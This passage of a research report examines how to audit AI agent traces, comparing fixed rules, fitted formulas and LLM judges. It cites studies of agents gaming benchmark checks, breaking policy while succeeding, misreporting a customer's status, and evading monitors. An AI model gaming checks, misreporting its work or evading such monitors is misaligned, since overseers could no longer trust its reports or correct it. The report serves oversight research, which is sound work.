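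C was also higher when judges had to find the cues themselves (.13) than when researchers gave them the values (.03), probably because the searching judges picked up information that the researchers hadn't recorded. A model judge reading a raw trace also has to find the cues itself. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) compared an LLM judge with a version that used only rule-based labels of each step's status. It attributes the gap to information that the labels lacked, such as whether a visible error was a symptom of an earlier mistake.

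Rs is harder to interpret for an LLM than for a person. It falls when a judge is erratic, but also when a judge consistently follows a policy that isn't a weighted sum, such as "flag a large refund only if the customer is new". Among clinicians, a low Rs mostly reflects erratic judgment. Goldberg reports that a weighted sum typically predicts their judgments about as well as their reliability allows. LLMs are often more consistent than people in labeling tasks, according to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025). A perfectly repeatable LLM could still have an Rs of 0.75, and a formula that imitated it would discard part of its policy without removing any noise.

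With an LLM, researchers can also look inside the judge. *Represented but misread* (2026) separates the cues a model encodes internally from how it uses them to reach an answer. Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, mainly changes how the model uses the cues. An LLM can therefore register a relevant fact and still misuse it, as Einhorn's pathologists did with their biopsy slides. A team without access to a model's internals can still use the lens model to compare how LLMs and organizations weight the same cues, as *Whose Alignment?* (2026) does.

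### Replacing judges with models of themselves

Goldberg wanted to improve expert predictions in fields where too little is known about outcomes to fit a formula to them. One of his examples is a psychologist at a suicide prevention center, who can code the details of each call but only occasionally learns what happened to the caller. He proposed fitting a weighted sum to the psychologist's past judgments and using the sum from then on. Researchers in this field call the method bootstrapping, but it is unrelated to the statistical resampling technique of the same name.

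Goldberg tested the idea on 861 psychiatric patients whose hospital diagnoses, either neurotic or psychotic, were known. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated each patient from 11 scores on a personality test. A typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, and a typical model's had .31. The gain was small, but 86% of the models beat the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the models on only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still beat their psychologist.

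Modeling did not improve on the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings, however. The average correlated .35 with the diagnoses, and a model of it did slightly worse, at .33. Averaging had already removed much of the noise (Rs rose from .77 to .89) and kept the knowledge that the psychologists shared. C for the average rating was .13, above its break-even point of about .09, whereas a typical individual's C was .08, below a break-even point of about .13. An audit team that can average several verdicts per trace may therefore gain nothing by modeling its judge. Averaging several readings by one LLM helps less, though, because it can't cancel mistakes that the LLM makes every time.

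Results since then have varied by field. In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, models of judges added .12 to the correlation in education, .01 in medicine and −.03 in business. The overall gain was .07, or .23 after corrections for measurement error and similar problems, so the estimate depends heavily on the corrections. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found that the method worked better when the outcome was objective than when it was an opinion or a test score. This is a problem for auditors, because they would have most reason to imitate a judge when they have no objective outcome to fit a formula to.

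A formula fitted to a judge's verdicts also reproduces the judge's mistaken assumptions. If an LLM judge treats a polite reply as a sign that the agent followed procedure, the formula will give politeness the same undeserved weight and apply it more consistently than the LLM does.

### Equal weights

Goldberg thought his models worked because they extracted a sound policy from the judges' erratic behavior. If so, the judges' weights should be better than arbitrary ones. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this. For each of five prediction tasks, they generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each cue counted for or against the outcome. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows correlations with the true outcome.

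| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Value of an ellipse, set by a formula | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

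Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, so the judges' weights can't explain why Goldberg's models worked. The useful expertise was in choosing the cues and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes had drawn a similar conclusion in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), whose subtitle refers to the superiority of random linear models to real judges.

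Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank cases similarly. If X and Y are unrelated cues on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at .80. Each cue has to point the same way whatever the values of the other cues, but the true relationship doesn't have to be a weighted sum. In the ellipse task, the experimenters calculated the value by multiplying features together, and equal weights still reached .97.

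Equal weights even beat fitted ones in three of the four tasks where Dawes gives both. Fitted weights did better in the task with 861 patients and 11 cues, or about 78 cases per cue. The grade predictions had 90 students and 10 cues, or 9 cases per cue. Dawes advises having 15 to 20 cases per cue before expecting fitted weights to do better on new cases. With fewer, fitted weights are likely to overfit.

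How someone prepares the cues can matter more than the weights they assign. In a 1976 study by Libby, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and models of the officers classified 72% correctly, one of the few results in favor of the judges. Goldberg then noticed that many of the financial ratios had a few extreme values. After he rescaled them, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly. Counts from agent traces, such as the number of tool calls, could easily have the same problem, since a few runs last far longer than the rest.

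Correlation isn't always the right measure of success. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that it implicitly treats errors in either direction as equally serious, so it ignores the difference between a miss and a false alarm. Dawes replies to a similar objection that a graduate school with a fixed number of places only needs to rank its applicants, and correlation reflects ranking well. His argument also applies to an audit team with time to review the 100 most suspicious traces each week. But a monitor that must decide on each action separately needs a threshold, which even a good ranking doesn't provide.

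### Which audits meet the conditions

The refund desk could have requirements of very different kinds:

| Requirement | Can anyone confirm a violation? | Can code read the relevant facts? | Are labeled cases needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check eligibility before refunding | Yes, from the log | Yes | No |
| Refuse claims that look fraudulent | Often, after an investigation | Mostly | Yes, and they build up over time |
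| Explain fees fairly | Only by asking more people | Not until a reader has labeled them | Yes, and people must supply each one |
| Never sabotage the work in secret | Rarely | In part | Yes, but very few exist |

The fraud requirement is the closest to the problems Meehl studied. Several uncertain signs point to an outcome that someone eventually learns, so a fitted formula should do well. For fair explanations, a formula could combine a reader's answers to simpler questions, but a team could test it only against people's opinions. For secret sabotage, a team lacks both known outcomes and enough cases, and no method of combining facts can make up for that.

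Equal weights are an option when nobody can measure the outcome. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, which led to a dispute. The two sides argued over particular bullets, and both looked to ballistics experts for support. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers which qualities mattered and had the experts rate each bullet on those qualities. They then weighted the qualities equally because the policymakers couldn't agree on weights. All parties accepted the resulting choice. In an audit, compliance staff could similarly choose the criteria, and reviewers could score each trace on them.

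**Too few labeled cases.** Test sets of agent traces are often small for fitting weights. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* used sets of 44 and 29 traces. By Dawes's ratio, the larger set would support between two and three weights. All the traces also came from failed runs, so they can't be used to fit a formula that separates faulty runs from proper ones. The shortage is worse when violations are rare. A formula with ten cues needs 150 to 200 cases, but if 1% of runs contain a violation, a random sample of 200 will include about two. Collecting 150 violations would take roughly 15,000 labeled traces.

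A simulator can produce labels with much less work. Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct runs and so knew the true label of all 400 traces. However, whoever builds a simulator also decides how common each fault is, so a formula fitted to its traces would reflect those invented frequencies.

Where labels are plentiful, researchers have fitted formulas to agent traces, mostly to predict whether the agent will fail at its task. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduce each message to a type of activity, such as a call to a certain tool, and record which activities follow which. A classifier then predicts failure from features such as how often each activity occurs, how many errors accompany it and how unusual the sequence is. They report the classifier's AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a random failed run a higher risk score than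 a random successful one. Guessing would give 0.5. The classifier reached 0.94 on customer service tasks for a telecom company and 0.89 on a set of traces labeled safe or unsafe.

Figures like these can mislead. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues give the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the runs and scores each task by its failure rate has an AUROC of .90 over all 20 runs, but within either task it does no better than chance (.50). On full benchmarks, predictors of this kind reached up to .945. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same task by the same model, monitors that judged runs from their early stages scored .50 to .55.

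This is a practical case of Recht's point about scoring. When scores are averaged over mixed tasks, a formula can do well by identifying little more than which tasks are hard. Auditors could reasonably use such a formula to choose which tasks to review more, but it provides no evidence that a particular run went wrong. The signal grew stronger later in the runs, so an auditor with the finished trace is better placed than an early monitor. Even so, tests of a formula for auditing should compare proper and faulty runs of the same task.

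A high base rate can also make a formula look better than it is. Cho and colleagues' simple two-condition monitor for a coding agent scored .904 on F1, a measure that combines precision and detection rate. But 84% of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored .914.

Equal weighting depends on each cue consistently pointing in the same direction. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 coding runs in which an agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, but the relationship often reversed when researchers compared different agents on the same task. A rule that treats long runs as suspicious could therefore work for one agent but give misleading results when applied to several.

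Formulas also lose accuracy as the world changes. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades after they stop working well. Developers can replace an agent's underlying model overnight. On customer service tasks, Cho and colleagues' average AUROC fell from .88 to .79 when they applied a predictor fitted on one model's traces to another model's traces. *EarlyEval* (2026) trains predictors for use on agents outside their training data, which would avoid much refitting, but a team should still expect some loss of accuracy and measure it.

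### Fitted formulas and hand-written rules

Meehl distinguished mechanical rules, which follow any fixed procedure, from actuarial rules, which are based on past frequencies. Recht uses eligibility for a tax credit as an example of a rule that is mechanical but not actuarial. The rule sets fixed limits on income and expenses, and it isn't derived from data because it doesn't predict anything.

The rule that flags a refund without an eligibility check is of the same kind. The missing check is itself the violation, so if the code matches the requirement, the probability of a violation is 1 for every trace the rule flags and 0 for every other trace. The verdict doesn't depend on the relative weight given to false alarms and misses, and labeled data wouldn't improve it, so the human evidence has no bearing on this rule.

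Many other hand-written rules are predictions. An engineer might flag any run with more than 40 tool calls, or any reply that contains the word "guarantee", because such runs have seemed to go wrong before. The human evidence partly supports such rules. Burgess's count of favorable facts and Dawes's equal-weight formulas also used cues chosen by people, without any fitting, and they did well. But those formulas added up several cues, so one misleading cue could do only limited harm. A set of audit rules usually flags a run if it triggers any one of them. Ten independent rules that each flag 1% of proper runs will together flag nearly 10% of them. Counting how many rules a trace triggers, and flagging only the higher counts, would be closer to what Burgess and Dawes tested.

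Researchers also checked those formulas against outcomes, which engineers may never do for a rule of thumb. The check can be simple. Suppose reviewers read 200 traces flagged by the 40-call rule and confirm violations in 10. A flagged trace then has about a 5% chance of containing a violation. That justifies the rule if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, where the threshold is 2%, but not if it is 10 times as bad, where the threshold is 9%. This check turns the engineer's guess into an actuarial rule with one group and one rate, and the team will need to measure that rate again when the agent changes.

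## How fixed rules fail

Most failures of fixed rules happen in one of five ways. The rule's author may not have considered the case. The rule may match too strictly or too loosely. It may check only the end state and ignore how the agent got there. The log may omit the fact that matters. The tools may also change without anyone updating the rule. Researchers who audited the rules that grade AI agents found all five, and some of the faults affected more than a quarter of a test set. An engineer can usually repair a wrong rule once somebody finds the fault, but finding it takes a lot of skilled work, and missed violations are much harder to find than false alarms.

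### Cases nobody foresaw

MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Each of its rules had a pattern and an action, which the program carried out if the pattern matched the facts the doctor had typed in. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reports that in its intended use MYCIN scored better than practicing physicians and about as well as specialists. But if a doctor told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before that because nobody had treated the diarrhea.

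MYCIN's rules referred to bacteria, symptoms, tests and treatments, but not to illness or death, so they could not represent the risk that the disease would act faster than the drug. McCarthy calls such programs "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually give no warning when a case falls outside it. He expected a doctor to notice the gap and look elsewhere for advice, but an automated audit may have no reader who would do the same.

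Legal philosophers have studied the same difficulty with rules that people apply. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, which Hart placed in its core, but a bicycle falls in the surrounding "penumbra" of uncertain cases. Hart later called this tendency of rules to become uncertain at the edges their "open texture". Writing the rule as code removes the uncertainty, because the program must return some verdict on the bicycle, but whoever types the list of vehicles then decides that case in advance, perhaps without noticing.

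A rule can also give a bad result when its wording is clear. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, discusses two examples from Hart's opponent Lon Fuller. In one, a group wants to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. In the other, which Schauer thinks is better, a passenger nods off while waiting for a delayed train and so breaks a rule against sleeping in the station. The rule was meant to stop people from living there. The passenger really is asleep, so the rule needs an exception rather than a more precise definition of sleep.

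Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without considering its purpose. Schauer replies that the truck example works only because a truck plainly is a vehicle; a memorial bed of poppies would raise no question. In a later paper, *On the Open Texture of Law*, Schauer (2011) also rejects the view that legal rules must always be open to unforeseen exceptions. An organization can likewise enforce an audit rule to the letter and accept an occasional bad result in return for predictable verdicts.

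*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a case from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the airline's policy did not let her cancel. The agent correctly refused, then offered her a new booking for $186, which the policy allowed, and she accepted. The test's designers had considered only refusals and forbidden changes, so their check required an unchanged database. The agent passed only because the simulation ended before it could make the booking, which would have changed the database and failed the check.

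### Matches that are too strict or too loose

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent changes the code to fix a problem, and tests it can't see determine whether it succeeded. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

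| Fault | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests require features that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |

One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't in the task description. A correct solution that uses any other name fails before the tests check its behavior.

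OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. Hart similarly criticized legal scholars for judging how uncertain the law was from difficult appeal cases. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the benchmark's problems would have serious faults. That is still above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate, given on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

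Choosing problems that a model fails also misses tests that are too lenient, because a problem with a lenient test looks solved. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix. The same set of tests therefore accepts some incorrect fixes as well as rejecting some correct ones.

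OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and engineers judged 249 of them (34.1% of the benchmark) to be broken. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task description specified one space, but the hidden test required two.

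Rules that match text can pass bad behavior and flag acceptable behavior. Some τ-bench tasks require only that the agent's reply contain certain text. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent could pass these tasks by sending the customer the entire database. An audit rule that flags the word "guarantee" would also flag "we cannot guarantee a delivery date".

### End states that ignore the process

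The improper refund run passed a state check because it left the same database as the proper one. τ-bench has the same weakness. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the benchmark counts the task as a success if the database stays unchanged. An agent that returns empty responses therefore passes all of these tasks. It scored 38% overall, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. Comparing the databases more thoroughly would not help, since a correct refusal and an empty response leave the same database. The test has to examine the trace or the reply as well.

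Cao and colleagues measured how often agents that completed their tasks broke rules in the process. They gave GPT-5 each transcript, the company's policy and the expected result, and had it check six requirements, including whether the agent obeyed the policy, reported data accurately and did what it claimed to have done. They stopped counting a success if it involved any violation.

| Agent's model | Tasks | Success rate on τ-bench | Success rate without violations | Share of successes with a violation |
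|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the shop tasks, Mistral's model beats Kimi's by the benchmark's own measure and loses to it once violations count.

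These figures depend on a model judge, but Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that it had flagged and agreed with it on 124, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the airline results. Their review doesn't show how many violations the judge missed, so the true shares could be higher. The standard is also strict, because misquoting a price disqualifies a run, as does cancelling a ticket against the policy. Depending on the model, only 24% to 35% of the airline violations were actions or decisions that broke policy. Most of the others were false statements about policies or prices, which a rule that checks only tool calls would also miss.

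In one of the confirmed cases, a customer claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note that described her as a Gold member. The run passed because the benchmark required only a profile lookup and an unchanged database. The colleague might well have trusted the note and paid her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

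### Facts the log leaves out

Even a rule that examines every step can be wrong if the log doesn't record the event that matters. CVE-Bench, a benchmark for cybersecurity agents, includes an attack in which the intruder can't read a database directly, so it sends a query that makes the database pause if a guess is true, and then times the response. The benchmark's rule looked for the pause command, `SLEEP`, in the database log. But the log contained the text of each query and didn't show whether the database had executed the command, so an agent could pass by writing `SLEEP` anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated agents' success by 32.5 percentage points.

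Traces of tool calls have a similar gap. Suppose a coding agent must run the tests before it commits a change (saves it to the project's history). If the agent writes and runs a script that makes the commit, the trace may show only that it ran a script, and a rule that searches the tool calls for a commit will find nothing. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into the operating system, where the commit command is visible whichever program issues it. This catches commits made by ordinary scripts. An agent that built its own version of the commit program could still evade a rule that matches the command by name, although its file and network activity would remain visible.

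Some facts are not recorded in any log. Zheng and colleagues collected instructions from real projects, including one that forbids an agent from updating software dependencies without approval. If a manager approved an update in a meeting, only the people who were there can confirm it.

### Rules that go stale

A correct rule can become wrong when the agent's environment changes. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, and some of its checks look for particular elements in the code of live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section no longer worked because the sites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. As a result, the benchmark understated one agent's success rate by 28 percentage points.

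A change in the tools can also make a rule stop finding violations. If a developer renames the refund desk's `issue_refund` tool, the eligibility rule will find no refunds to check and will pass every run. Renaming `check_eligibility` will make the rule flag every refund, which somebody will notice the same day. A team can guard against missed violations by counting how many refunds the rule examines each day and by regularly running it on a trace with a known violation.

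MYCIN failed more safely on new bacteria than on cholera. Researchers came to understand the bacteria behind Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and McCarthy complains that it answered any new bacterium with "unrecognized response". That is a good way for an audit rule to fail, because returning "unrecognized tool" for an unfamiliar name prompts someone to update the rule, while returning "passed" does not.

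### Repairing rules and the cost of upkeep

A wrong rule returns the same wrong verdict on the same trace every time, so an engineer can reproduce the fault, change the code and rerun every stored trace to see which other verdicts change. Zhu and colleagues repaired CVE-Bench's `SLEEP` check and found a second fault. In trial runs, agents kept succeeding at an attack that was supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but the agents could contact the server themselves. Success rates fell by 10% once the researchers blocked this shortcut.

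A team can run two useful tests of a rule with little effort. An agent that does nothing should fail, and a solution known to be correct should pass. The first test would have exposed τ-bench's problem with impossible requests, and a few correct solutions written by different people would have exposed many of the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified.

A repair also needs testing on runs other than the ones that prompted it. Mohammadi's original eight rules missed every run in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. An added rule that required the steps in the right sequence caught all 50 of these faults and raised no false alarms on the scripted correct runs. But when an LLM controlled the agent, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed. Some of those flags may be correct, since the original rules didn't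 check for this fault. Others may mark harmless variations that were absent from the scripted runs, which all follow nearly the same steps. Someone would have to read the 27 runs to tell which flags are correct.

That kind of reading takes the most work. SWE-bench Verified was itself made to fix an older benchmark. In 2024, three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, about 5,100 reviews in total, and the best 500 problems were kept. At least 82 seriously faulty problems remained. Coding benchmarks are an extreme case because every task has its own tests. A company can apply one eligibility rule to all its refunds, so reviewing that rule carefully adds very little work per run.

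AI models are making the reviews cheaper. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents investigated the suspicious tasks and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process identified 200 broken tasks, while the engineers identified 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete work pass, which are the easiest errors to overlook. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent process.

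Writing the rules also costs money. Zheng and colleagues examined the instructions that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents and identified 1,127 requirements that software could in principle check from files or system activity. Only 26.4% of these, such as "Never push to main directly", contained everything needed to write a rule. Another 64.2% depended on facts about the project, such as which command runs its tests, and 9.4% depended on the current task. Someone who knows the project can supply most of the missing facts once, but the resulting rule won't fit other projects and will need updating if the test command changes.

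Zheng and colleagues propose that agents write these rules themselves but be unable to weaken rules set by a higher authority. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, safety rules that an agent wrote before starting work prevented 74% of the unsafe behavior. This saves a lot of human effort, but the remaining 26% would still need another check.

Of a rule's errors, missed violations take the most work to find. Reviewers read the runs that a rule flags, so they find its false alarms as they work, but nobody routinely reads the runs it passes. In the earlier hypothetical audit of 10,000 traces, the fixed rule missed 40 violations among 9,930 unflagged runs, so a reviewer who sampled those runs at random would read about 250 for each violation found. Planting known violations in test traces takes much less work, but people can only plant the kinds of violation they have already thought of.

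## How model judges err

An LLM judge is software, like a fixed rule, but it assesses a trace as a whole, as Meehl's clinicians did with their cases, and nobody can see how it weighs the evidence. In 2026 studies, judges mostly gave the same verdict when given the same input again, but changing the question changed their error rates considerably. Their agreement with people ranged from nearly perfect to no better than chance, depending on the requirement. Judges from different companies also tended to make the same mistakes, so a second judge catches fewer errors than one might expect.

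### A clinician or a formula?

Running a judge twice on the same input tests whether it is mechanical in Meehl's sense, because a mechanical procedure always repeats its predictions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran this test on LLM judges and on decision models, which are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The judges scored essays, chatbot replies and dialogues, not agent traces.

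- Perplexity's Decider, a decision model, gave identical verdicts and probabilities in two runs a few minutes apart.
- Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, changed about 3% of its verdicts at least once in five passes over a set of chemistry answers.
- GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper LLMs, gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 items in two runs. The other 13% changed (95% confidence interval roughly 8% to 22%). Luna always runs with some randomness in its choice of words, which probably explains part of this.

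By Meehl's test, which requires the same verdict on identical input, the Decider is a formula, at least over a few minutes, and Luna is not quite one. But that is a low bar, because a formula's verdict also doesn't depend on how the question is phrased, while these models' verdicts do. Jev rated dialogue turns correctly 56% of the time when it had to choose a label and 67% when it had to place the turn on a scale, with the same descriptions of the levels. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that asking judges to quote evidence for any violation they reported made them miss fewer open safety violations but raise many more false alarms.

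The model behind a judge can change too. Mohammadi found that detection rates at the refund desk shifted between model versions, and providers sometimes update a model without renaming it. A team that relies on an LLM judge should keep the same model version where the provider allows it, and rerun the judge on a set of labeled traces whenever the model or the prompt changes.

For most purposes, then, an LLM judge is more like a clinician who is unusually consistent from day to day than a formula. The formulas' record against experts doesn't carry over to LLM judges, because those formulas applied known weights to a short list of facts. An LLM judge can apply different weights to each trace, even if it usually gives the same verdict when rerun on the same trace.

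### Known biases and how to measure them

Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that LLM judges favored answers in certain positions, longer answers and text written by the same model. Most of that work asked a judge to pick the better of two answers, and the models are now obsolete, so the sizes of those effects are history. The tests are still useful:

| Bias | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Order of presentation | Show the same two answers in both orders and count how often the preferred answer changes |
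| Length | Add text that contains no new information and count how often the verdict changes |
| Preference for its own model family | Compare the judge's scores with people's, separately for its own family's runs and for other runs |
| Leniency | Subtract people's average score from the judge's average score on the same runs |

Order matters less when a judge audits one trace at a time, but it can still affect the verdict. A judge may favor the first of several permitted verdicts, which is why Rao and Callison-Burch shuffled the options for their LLM judges. A judge may also pay less attention to evidence in the middle of a long trace than to evidence at either end.

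A judge may pass more runs from its own model family because it favors them, because they are better, or both. Separating the two causes requires human labels. Suppose a judge passes 90% of its own family's runs and 80% of other runs, while people pass 85% and 80% of the same runs. Five points of the judge's ten-point gap reflect a real difference between the agents, and the other five reflect the judge's preference for its own family.

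*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to judge how safely 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 itself, handled everyday conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, with a safety rate of 92.7% against 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The gap is far smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so it isn't evidence of favoritism, but even a slight preference could have decided the order. A company that audits an agent with a judge from the same model family has the same problem, and using a judge from another developer is an easy precaution.

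Most of the 2026 evidence suggests that model judges are stricter than human raters, not more lenient. Rao and Callison-Burch compared five judges (three LLMs and two versions of Jev) with human raters on seven sets of graded items, and the judge's average score was lower in 31 of the 35 comparisons. On essays by language learners, the human raters put 36% of their ratings in the top two of five levels, while none of these judges put more than about 4% there. The raters had each benchmark's own instructions and the judges had shorter criteria, so the judges may have lacked conventions that the raters knew. The Decider was less severe and matched the raters' accuracy on the essays.

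Strict reading also explains most of the disagreements between the judge and people in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026). The judge, built by Scale AI, applied 2,586 criteria to the work of a personal-assistant agent and disagreed with people on 65. In 48 of these, the judge read the criterion more strictly than people did, often failing a run over the criterion's literal wording or one subclause. In all but three of the 65, the dispute was about what the criterion meant rather than what the agent had done. Rewriting those criteria would probably help more than using a stronger model.

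### Agreement with people depends on the requirement

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, tested judges on logs of coding agents. Three annotators labeled 200 runs on four requirements, and the majority label counted as correct. The table gives each judge's rate of agreement with that label, followed by Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

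A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Did the agent... | Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the required files and no others? | 96.5% (.85) | 85% (.08) | 85% (−.01) |
| Do what the user asked? | 72% (.37) | 68.5% (−.12) | 70.5% (−.03) |
| Leave its software environment intact? | 92.5% (−.01) | 98% (−.01) | 74% (−.01) |
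| Avoid wasting computing resources? | 93.5% (−.02) | 98% (−.01) | 48% (.01) |

Do and colleagues describe agreement between judges and people as strong on every requirement except following the user's instructions. For file reads, that description fits Gemini. The other two judges agreed with people 85% of the time, but their kappas are near zero, so most of that agreement could be chance. The file-read requirement is also unusually mechanical, because the judge only checks the log for each file on a given list, which code could do in many systems.

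The result for the software environment is much weaker than Gemini's 92.5% agreement with the annotators suggests. Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the rarity of violations, which does lower κ. But the three judges' figures are consistent only if the annotators found a single violation in the 200 runs and all three judges missed it. Gemini's other 14 disagreements would then all be false alarms, and a program that never flagged anything would have agreed with the annotators 99.5% of the time. The sample therefore provides no evidence that any of the judges can detect this violation. This matters because the benchmark also relied on Gemini's judgments for its finding that one agent compromised its environment in 53% of system tasks.

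It is harder to judge whether the agent did what the user asked, because the judge must follow every action through a long log and then give one answer covering all the requirements. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Parsing the Stream*, found a similar weakness when they asked two Claude models factual questions about 12 long agent sessions. The stronger model scored 0.48 after reading the end of the raw trace and 0.87 after reading a summary compiled by code. The difference was largest for questions about the whole run, such as which files the agent had touched. The comparison favors the summary, since the raw excerpt left out earlier steps and the questions matched the summary's fields. Still, an auditor whose traces exceed the judge's reading limit also has to leave out part of the run, and code can collect facts like these from the full trace beforehand.

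A precise definition of the violation seems to help model judges a great deal. For *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote down which actions would count as harm in each of 250 computer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, then used these notes to judge the runs of two agents. It agreed with independent experts at a weighted κ of .95 for one agent and .86 for the other. On the coding logs, only Gemini's verdicts on file reads came close to that level of agreement. Harm was common in these runs, so the high kappas reflect violations that the judge caught. However, someone must write a note for every task, which brings back some of the work of writing rules.

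A model judge's accuracy also depends on the evidence it is given. Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in 637 runs and paired each with a clean run. A judge that read only the agent's reply did worse than chance, flagging 51% of the faulty runs and 68% of the clean ones. With the full trace, the same judge flagged 84% of the faulty runs and 13% of the clean ones. Scale AI's own system, which also inspects the final state of the environment, flagged 97% and 2%.

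### Misses against false alarms

Yang and colleagues measured how often 22 models used as judges missed misbehavior and how often they raised false alarms. Their test set has 1,505 examples of misbehavior in question answering, programming and reasoning, each paired with an acceptable response to the same task. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −.54 between the two rates.

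Part of the difference between judges is therefore only in how cautious they are, just as the doctors and diagnostic rules had different thresholds for calling a patient ill. But a correlation of −.54 accounts for less than a third of the variation, and many models were worse than some competitor on both error rates. Choosing a better judge can reduce both errors, while telling the same judge to be more vigilant usually reduces one and increases the other.

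The errors also varied by type of misbehavior:

- Open safety violations, such as insecure code, were the easiest to catch.
- When a model had let a hint in the question sway its answer, judges usually missed it and seldom raised false alarms. Asking for a quotation helped little, probably because no single passage contained the fault.
- Results for gaming a task's scoring fell between these two and varied widely from model to model.

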